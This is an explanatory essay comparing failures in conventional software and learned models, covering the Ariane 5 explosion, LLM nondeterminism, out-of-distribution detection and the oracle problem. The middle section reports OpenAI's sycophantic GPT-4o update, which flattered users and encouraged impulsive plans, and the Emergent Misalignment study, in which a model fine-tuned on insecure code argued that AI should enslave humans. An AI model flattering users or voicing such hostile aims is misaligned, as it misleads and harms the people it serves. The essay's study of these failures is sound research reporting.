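The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4.

Two identical guidance units measured the rocket's movements, one active and one in reserve. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, though it served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, keeping it running let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 used a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature.

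The alignment code calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so nearly 37 seconds after the sequence began, the number exceeded that limit and the conversion caused an error.

The specification required a guidance unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This makes sense if errors come from random hardware failures, because the reserve unit can take over. But the reserve unit was running the same code on the same flight and had shut down one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel through the air.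 The forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the guidance units' specification.

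The project had also planned to use the real guidance units in its simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 it decided to use software substitutes. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units. A ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault.

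This accident resembles the case of the classifier that accepts a cat. In both cases, the program had worked on the inputs its developers had in mind, and nobody had decided what it should do with the new ones. The tests also covered the same narrow range of inputs as the development work. Adding a second, identical unit didn't help, just as running a second copy of the same classifier on the cat wouldn't.

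But the investigators could fully explain the Ariane 5 failure. They read the memory of both recovered units, reproduced the error in simulation and found the instruction that caused it. Kuhn and colleagues class the failure as one with a single triggering condition, a horizontal speed higher than Ariane 4's. The software had never run on such a flight, but a tester with the right flight data could have found the fault on the first attempt.

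### Is a learned model random?

Once training has ended, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, though people often explain the unpredictability of AI by saying that it is random. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing AI for driverless trains, calls neural networks statistical because they assign probabilities to possible answers and select the most probable one. That is a fair description, but always selecting the most probable answer involves no chance.

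Language models usually do add chance on purpose. Such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program running the model then draws a token at random with these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how much the draw favours the highest score. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at $T = 1$ and an 88% chance at $T = 0.5$. At temperature 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should produce the same reply.

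In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even with random sampling turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, starts its explanation with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

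A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines found that this is the main reason the order varies, rather than the unpredictable timing of parallel work on the chip, which is a common explanation. Other people's requests therefore change the rounding in one user's reply. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can decide which one ranks first, and everything after it can then differ.

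The company asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, although the company had made little effort to speed up the new calculations.

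Variation between runs therefore comes mostly from how people operate a model, and they can remove it if they accept the drawbacks. This variation matters more for agents, because a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. Conventional programs also vary between runs, which is why the second attempt succeeded for all but one of Tandem's 132 faults.

Removing the variation doesn't make a model's answers easier to predict. The passport classifier accepts the same photograph of a cat every time, so by Gray's definition its mistake behaves like a Bohrbug. Bohrbugs are supposed to be easy bugs, because a programmer can reproduce them and look for the cause. The classifier's mistake is easy to reproduce, but its cause is harder to find.

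### Repairs without a faulty line

A classifier's mistake can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Wiesbrock argues that one failed test doesn't even show that the classifier is defective, because users may be satisfied with one that is wrong once in 10,000 cases. Wiesbrock concludes that testers need many cases, in the same proportions as in actual use.

Retraining can fix the mistake but may also change answers elsewhere. Fixes to conventional software have a milder form of this problem. Gray reported that many outages at Tandem's customers came from known faults whose fixes the customers hadn't installed, but also that new and recently changed systems failed more often than others. One Tandem study recommended installing a software fix immediately only if the fault was already causing outages. However, a programmer can often trace which other parts of a conventional program use the changed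 lines.

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how this can go wrong with a learned model. The version OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later and explained the mistake on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, where sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

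OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as an additional training signal. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, and had given it to a small number of users. The results were mostly good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release covered sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

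OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, so this was partly an ordinary gap in testing, like the omission of Ariane 5's flight path from its tests. But before the flight, a reviewer could have checked the seven conversions that might fail, because the Ariane engineers could list them. OpenAI could list its changes to training, but not the behaviours that those changes would affect.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found a stranger side effect. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes arguing that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

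A comparison model trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone can't explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. The researchers had selected the eight questions, and the rate was about 6% on a broader set chosen in advance. They had also trained the model on deliberately harmful examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal updates have such effects. But a developer who tested the model only on programming tasks after this training would have missed the effect.

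Later work suggests that it may be possible to locate such faults. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns in a model's internal activity that were closely connected with the hostile answers. Strengthening or weakening these patterns made the answers more or less likely. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour. This is still some way from finding a faulty line of code, because the researchers first had to know which behaviour to look for, but it shows that they can examine a model's internal workings to some extent.

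### Is a wrong answer a bug?

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that "bug" is the wrong word for a model's mistake. In *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering* (2020), he defines a bug in the usual way, as a difference between what a program does and what its specification requires. People use machine learning when they can't write such a specification, so a wrong answer doesn't violate one. The developer can only ask whether the model is right often enough to be useful.

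Kästner compares the learned model itself to a specification. An analyst who writes requirements for a payroll program interviews people and states general rules, while a training procedure derives rules from examples. Validation checks whether a specification fits what its users need, and verification checks whether a program follows its specification. On this view, a developer whose classifier wrongly accepts a cat should ask what the examples left out, just as an analyst would ask whom they forgot to interview.

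This works well for a worn passport that the classifier mistakes for a forgery. Experts might disagree about that passport too, and an airport may accept that a small share of genuine passports need a second look. It works less well for the cat, because although nobody can write a rule that recognises every passport from its pixels, anyone can state that the checker must refuse cats. That requirement is not a complete specification, but accepting a cat still violates it. Developers also make ordinary programming errors when they prepare data and train models. If a script swaps the labels of some genuine and forged passports, the resulting mistakes come from an ordinary bug.

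The distinction also applies to conventional software. The company that built Ariane 5's guidance units followed its specification when it made them shut down after an error, but the specification was wrong for that rocket. So errors in requirements existed long before machine learning. Learned models have more of them because developers use these models for tasks whose requirements nobody can fully write down.

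### How well can people predict a model's mistakes?

Human mistakes tend to follow patterns. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong and may admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that the errors of language models lack these patterns. They say that the errors are spread fairly evenly across topics and that the models' answers sound equally confident whether right or wrong. A model might correctly explain what makes a product profitable but still make a basic error about what money is. If so, checks designed for people would work badly, such as testing the difficult parts of a job and assuming that the easy parts will be fine.

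The essay gives examples rather than measurements, and it also describes some similarities between models and people. Small changes in wording affect a model's answers, but they also affect people's answers to opinion polls. Conventional software also makes mistakes that people typically wouldn't. A rocket's guidance software can work correctly for half a minute and then stop giving correct directions because one number passed 32,767.

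Research on predicting failures gives more mixed evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR, compared models' success on tasks, mostly in software, with the time human experts needed for them. The best models of early 2025 completed almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but the clear relationship between models' success and human effort suggests that failures don't occur at random.

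But how hard people find a question does not reliably show whether a model will answer it correctly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that models did worse on questions that people considered harder, but that there was no level of difficulty at which the models could be trusted not to make mistakes. Testers can therefore expect more failures on hard questions, but they still need to test easy ones.

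In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict whether an AI model would answer individual questions correctly. They rated questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge each required. They then trained another program on a model's past results to predict which combinations of demands the model could handle. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported about 88% accuracy in predicting the results of models such as GPT-4o. The method did better than predictions based only on the text of the questions, especially for kinds of task not in the predictor's training data.

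An accuracy of 88% is impressive only if always predicting success would do much worse. The errors also matter more in some uses than in others. An editor can use such predictions to decide which replies to check first, but a border officer can't wave through the cases a predictor labels safe if it is wrong in about one case in eight. The scales also measure how demanding a question is, and a photograph of a cat isn't demanding for a passport checker in that sense, because a person would refuse it at once.

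### Differences of degree and of kind

Both kinds of program have rare, surprising failures, and both can give answers that vary from one run to the next. Repairs have side effects in both, but a developer who retrains a model has less information for predicting where they will appear. Many different models can fit the same data equally well, and retraining can even replace one with another. These are differences of degree, and they don't always favour conventional software. For example, a classifier that repeats its mistake exactly is easier to study than a Heisenbug that appears once in 5,000 years.

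A learned model's lack of a complete specification comes more from its task than from the method used to build it. If programmers wrote rules by hand to recognise passports in photographs, they wouldn't have a complete specification either. Comparing a learned model that reads photographs with a conventional program that reads 88 characters mixes the difference in task with the difference in method.

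A better candidate for the difference is that each part of a conventional program has a purpose that people can examine. Somebody wrote each instruction in the Ariane software for a reason, and before the launch a reviewer could have asked whether that reason still held on a faster rocket, without needing an example of the failure. Nobody asked in time. The individual numbers in a classifier have no such reasons behind them. A reviewer can ask why the developer chose the training photographs, but not why the 300,000th number is 0.02 or whether that value is still right for a cat.

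This affects how far a tester can generalise from one passed test. A tester can read the conventional checker's code to see which dates it handles the same way, but has to try more photographs to find out whether a classifier handles two of them the same way. Research on the internal patterns of models may eventually provide something closer to reading the code. For now it partly explains behaviours that people have already noticed, whereas the cat is a problem because nobody has tried it yet.

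## Can a model notice that an input is unlike anything it was built for?

The passport classifier accepts a cat partly because it can't answer "neither". Developers can add that answer in several ways, some of which reuse numbers the classifier already computes, while others need more training. These methods catch many unfamiliar inputs, but how many depends heavily on what those inputs look like. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms are false.

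### Declining to answer

A classifier with a reject option can decline to choose a class. Under the rule Chow derived in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), it declines whenever its highest class probability falls below a threshold. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer refusals.

The threshold can come from costs, an approach that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces back to Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs $c_e$ and a manual check costs $c_r$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, so the classifier should decline when

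$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a manual check, the threshold is 0.98. In the earlier toy model, a normal passport scores 0.982 and just passes, while a worn one that scores 0.9 goes to an officer. A cat now goes to an officer too in the version of the model that scores it 0.881, but it still passes in the version that scores it 0.982.

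Chow assumed that the developer knows all the classes and their probabilities, but a cat belongs to none of those classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that, even among known classes, Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help a classifier that is overconfident only about forgeries, but they are still not designed for inputs outside the known classes, such as cats.

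### Limiting how far a class extends

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally defined open-set recognition, a harder task in which a classifier has to recognise the classes it was trained on and also reject inputs from classes missing from training. Genuine passports, for example, resemble each other, but things that are not passports may have nothing in common, so no collection of them is representative.

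Many classifiers divide the space of inputs with a plane and give everything on one side the same label, however far it is from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a penalty for this, the open space risk:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier accepts an input and 0 elsewhere. $O$ is the space far from the known examples, and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both this space and the examples. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies far from anything in the training data. Training has to keep both this ratio and the number of errors on the training data low.

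In the toy model, suppose $f_2$, the measure of forgery signs, can range from −100 to 100, and the classifier accepts everything below 0.5. Genuine passports have $f_2 = 0$, and we count anything within 0.5 of that as close. The accepted range is 100.5 long and 99.5 of it is far from any genuine passport, so the open space risk is 99%. Adding a second boundary at −0.75 shortens the accepted range to 1.25, of which only 0.25 is far from any genuine passport, so the risk falls to 20%.

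The "1-vs-set machine" of Scheirer and colleagues adds a second boundary of this kind. In the toy model, it would reject the blank sheet with $f_2 = -1$, which scored higher than a genuine passport. But it would still accept the cat, which has $f_2 = 0$ and lies between the two boundaries. The cat differs from a passport only in $f_1$, which the version with $w_1 = 0$ ignores.

### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

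Many later methods leave the trained classifier as it is and compute an extra score for each input. They flag the input as unfamiliar if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold.

The simplest score is the highest class probability, $\max_k p_k$, which Chow's rule also uses. Here it has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that this probability is misleading on its own, because classifiers are often very confident about unfamiliar inputs. The score can still work if classifiers are even more confident about familiar inputs. For example, a detector can flag a cat that scores 0.95 if nearly all passports score above 0.97.

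The energy score uses the raw outputs $f_k$ that a network computes for each class before it converts them to probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Large outputs give a low energy, so the detector flags inputs with a high energy. Suppose the two outputs are 10 and 2 for one photograph and 5 and −3 for another. The first output is 8 higher than the second in both cases, so both photographs get a highest probability of 0.9997, but their energies are about −10 and −5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) gives a real example in which a familiar and an unfamiliar image got probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Adding the same number to every output changes the energy but not the probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't directly control the energy. A difference like the one in the example therefore isn't guaranteed.

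A third kind of detector measures how far an input is from the training data. It doesn't compare pixels but features, the numbers $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its raw outputs. The developer calculates the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

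If the features vary independently, this amounts to dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. A difference of 1 adds 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but 100 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because $f_1$ hardly varies among passports, a cat photograph with $f_1 = 0$ would be extremely far from them. But this works only if the network has $f_1$ among its features, and it doesn't need $f_1$ to separate genuine passports from forged ones. A related detector uses the distance to the nearest training examples instead of the class averages.

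### Training on examples to reject

Developers can also collect examples of what the model should reject. In outlier exposure, they train the classifier to give these examples equal probabilities for all classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write the training error as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

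The first term is the usual error on familiar examples $x$ with labels $y$. The second is the error on rejection examples $x'$, whose target $u$ gives every class the same probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts.

In the toy model, photographs of cats would pull the cat's score towards 0.5, which means $b = 0$ and $w_1 = 4$. A threshold of 0.9 then rejects cats, but the library card with $f_1 = 0.7$ scores $\sigma(2.8) = 0.943$ and passes, because it looks more like a passport than the rejection examples do.

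*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves something similar for a method that trains the energy score on rejection examples. Ideally trained, the method is equivalent to an ordinary two-class classifier that separates the training data from those particular examples. If an input resembles neither group, the training examples again don't determine whether it is rejected.

Experiments also show that a model trained to reject certain examples can fail to reject inputs unlike them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to reject cups and skyscrapers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice. In *AOE* (2026), a classifier with outlier exposure scored 0.999 at separating its 100 familiar classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored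 only 0.767 on another collection of photographs and 0.807 on handwritten digits. The standard rejection examples for this benchmark are closely related to Tiny ImageNet, which probably explains the near-perfect score.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects when the images were altered or came from other sources. A passport checker trained this way might reject more pictures of cats, but also more genuine passports photographed with an unusual camera.

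### How researchers measure detectors

The scale from 0.5 to 1 is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If a detector gives familiar inputs higher scores $s$, its AUROC is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{in}}) > s(x_{\text{out}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(x_{\text{in}}) = s(x_{\text{out}})\big)$$

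The AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Researchers therefore also report the FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, though they differ on which inputs they call positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and reports the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets it so that the detector catches 95% of anomalies, and reports the share of normal inputs that it also flags. In both cases, a lower figure is better, and a detector no better than chance scores about 95%.

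### Results on current benchmarks

The usual test trains a model on one collection of images and uses others as unfamiliar inputs. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard benchmark, calls a collection "near" if it differs only in what the images show and "far" if it also differs clearly in style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the near collections contain photographs of other things, and the far ones include house numbers and textures.

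*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested a new detector, FOLD, on four versions of this benchmark, using ResNets, an older type of image network, as the classifiers. FOLD measures the curvature of the energy as the network's features change. FOLD-R combines FOLD with a method that cuts off unusually large features. The table gives AUROC and FPR95, averaged over near and far collections. The figures for the older detectors come from *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023).

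| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.90 / 37% | 0.79 / 57% | 0.87 / 43% | 0.82 / 57% |
| Energy | 0.90 / 48% | 0.80 / 56% | 0.88 / 45% | 0.84 / 50% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.88 / 38% | 0.66 / 76% | 0.70 / 69% | 0.67 / 72% |
| Nearest training examples | 0.92 / 28% | 0.82 / 56% | 0.89 / 40% | 0.83 / 49% |
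| FOLD-R | 0.92 / 31% | 0.82 / 51% | 0.89 / 39% | 0.88 / 40% |

The best average AUROC in the study was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the highest class probability, so ten years of newer detectors have brought only a modest improvement on these networks. Even FOLD-R has an average FPR95 of about 40%, which means that when it correctly identifies 95% of the inputs defined as positive, it misclassifies about 40% of the rest.

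Better classifiers help more. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, accepting an image as familiar if the model's highest class probability was above a threshold. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. The hardest collection of unfamiliar images came from the same source as the training data but showed other classes. A ResNet-50 accepted 77% of these images, while DINOv2, a much larger model pre-trained on images from the internet, accepted 56%.

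Document classifiers vary widely in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, trained classifiers that use a document's text, layout and image, leaving out one document type each time. The Mahalanobis distance then separated the missing type from the others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that the ability of image-only classifiers to separate unfamiliar documents fell towards chance. These classifiers also lost 14 to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources, while classifiers that use the text lost 3 to 4 points.

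Detectors can also fail almost completely. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, every detector that had no unfamiliar examples to learn from had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. A detector that works well on photographs may not work on other data.

Mistakes in the test can also make a detector look bad. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326 for one detector, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the classifier and the detector had both been trained on data that included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained, the AUROC was 0.911.

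### When one upload in 10,000 is not a document

Suppose a passport service receives a million uploads, of which 100 are not documents and the rest are genuine passports. A detector catches 95% of the non-documents and raises a false alarm for 5% of the passports, which is much better than the benchmark results above. It flags 95 non-documents and 49,995 genuine passports, so only about one alarm in 527 is correct.

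In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is unfamiliar, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches and FPR is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.01%. The AUROC gives no warning of this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

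The two definitions of FPR95 also lead to different results here. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 40%. If the 95% refers to familiar inputs, the detector finds 60 of the non-documents and flags about 50,000 passports. If it refers to unfamiliar inputs, the detector finds 95 and flags about 400,000.

A detector with many false alarms may still be useful. With a 5% false alarm rate, it narrows the search from a million uploads to about 50,000, and asking 50,000 people to take another photograph may be acceptable. If staff instead spend a minute checking each alarm, they need about 835 hours. The share of non-documents can also change quickly. If a trick spreads online and 10,000 of the next million uploads are not documents, about one alarm in six will be correct with the same detector and threshold.

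### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any training method could solve the problem in general. Such a method would receive only familiar examples. As the number of examples grew, its expected error would have to approach the lowest error the available models can achieve, at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

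They proved that this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in any of the combinations. For example, a good souvenir passport and a genuine one might produce the same photograph. The best decision then depends on how common souvenirs are, and photographs of genuine passports don't contain that information.

A second theorem covers the case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Detection is still not learnable in general under three conditions: the models have limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension"), at least one model would call any given input unfamiliar, and there is no limit on how many inputs a model can accept as familiar. Intuitively, detection is hard because any finite set of examples leaves gaps. If the training data contain no passports from a small country, they are compatible both with a detector that accepts unusual designs, which may let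 in a souvenir, and with one that rejects them, which may turn away that country's citizens.

Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection is learnable. For standard fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size meet that condition, but so many are possible that the guarantee has little bearing on a realistic training set. Detection is also learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extended the impossibility results to AUROC.

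*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, but showed that it becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from all possible familiar ones. A detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data fill the gaps. The number of examples needed may depend on the case, but if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size, one can state in advance how many are enough.

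Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have properties that make detection easier. For example, with a suitable set of features, an image of a cat is probably far from every passport image, though a souvenir passport may not be.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues agree that a dog should be distinguishable from a truck, but they object that detectors built on a classifier don't measure whether an input comes from a different source. A distance detector measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a probability detector measures whether the classifier is undecided between the known classes.

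In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then given dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, because its training had never required it to distinguish them, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The opposite mistake also occurs. A familiar photograph with several objects in it can get a low probability because more than one label is correct.

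The researchers then estimated how well a better detector could do with the same features. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones to learn from. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on the hardest collection. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they also used irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one collection made detection worse on others.

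Balachandran thinks detectors can do well on some data even if this criticism is right, and found a similar gap between ordinary detectors and a classifier trained on unfamiliar examples. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, and that an "anything else" class can work if its examples represent what the model will meet. The disagreement is mostly about whether detectors can be trusted with inputs that nobody anticipated. For the passport checker, a developer could measure distances with the features of a general image model, which already separate animals from documents. That would probably catch the cat, but it wouldn't show that the detector can catch other unexpected inputs.

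### What should happen after an alarm?

Detecting an unfamiliar input only helps if the system then responds sensibly. *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, a set of slides, mentions further investigation by another system or a person. A passport checker can also refuse the input or ask for a new photograph. Each response can fail even when the detector works, so each needs its own tests.

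Refusal is the safest response for the border but the hardest on travellers. Testers can send the program a fake alarm and check that the gate stays shut. They should also make the detector crash or respond too late, because a program that treats a missing answer as "no alarm" will let everything through. They need to count refusals of genuine passports by country and design, since rare designs are the most likely to look unfamiliar.

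Asking for another photograph is a milder response to an alarm. If false alarms came only from bad lighting or blur and each attempt were independent, allowing a second attempt would reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. An unusual passport design, however, will probably trigger the alarm every time. More attempts also help someone trying to get a non-document accepted, such as a photograph of a cat. A detector that misses 5% of non-documents on each attempt would accept one within three attempts about 14% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Testers should therefore measure error rates over whole sessions, with the limit on attempts in place, rather than for single photographs.

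A person can recognise a cat at once, but in the example above only one alarm in 527 is correct, so staff may see hundreds of genuine passports in a row and start to approve them out of habit. Testers can measure this by mixing known non-documents into the normal queue and counting how many the staff catch at their usual working speed.

The checker can also use conventional rules, which can be tested with the methods for conventional software. It can require a machine-readable zone with correct check digits, or read the passport's chip, if it has one, and verify the issuing country's digital signature. A photograph of a cat has no machine-readable zone, so the first rule would refuse it even if the detector missed it. There is little reason to wait for the detector to raise an alarm before applying that rule. But someone could photograph a cat above two printed lines of machine-readable text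 with correct check digits. That photograph would pass the check-digit rule and might pass the classifier too, so testers need to try it on the complete system as well as on each part.

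## How can a result be judged when nobody can write down the right answer in advance?

Testers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the oracle problem. A tester who holds a cat in front of a passport checker knows the right answer in advance, but with other inputs may not know it even after the program replies. Two trained officers can disagree about a worn passport with a lifted corner, and a language model asked why the gate stayed shut could word an acceptable reply in many ways. Testers can still find faults without solving the oracle problem, mostly by checking something weaker than correctness.

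### Programs without an oracle

This problem predates today's AI systems. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if the right output is too difficult to work out in practice. People often write a program because they don't know the answer, and some programs produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker suggested comparing such a program's output with that of a second, independently written program, or running it on simple inputs with known answers.

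*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts 694 publications into four groups. In 317 of them, the oracle (the means of judging whether an output is correct) comes from a formal specification, and in 245 it comes from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 cover methods that detect only obvious faults, such as crashes. The remaining 56 cover ways to reduce the work when a person has to judge the outputs.

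The survey also defines two ways an oracle can be reliable. Let $G(a)$ mean that a behaviour $a$ is correct and $D(a)$ that the oracle accepts it. The oracle is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$ and complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. An unsound oracle can miss a fault, and an incomplete one can raise a false alarm. An oracle that accepts everything is complete but useless. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore describes an oracle more modestly, as a tool that helps a tester decide whether a program passed.

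People can usually supply the right answers for a passport classifier, but labelling a million photographs at 10 seconds each takes almost 2,800 hours. Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that developers who build on a ready-made language model often have no labelled examples, because they didn't need any for training. Even paid labellers may disagree about what a correct reply looks like.

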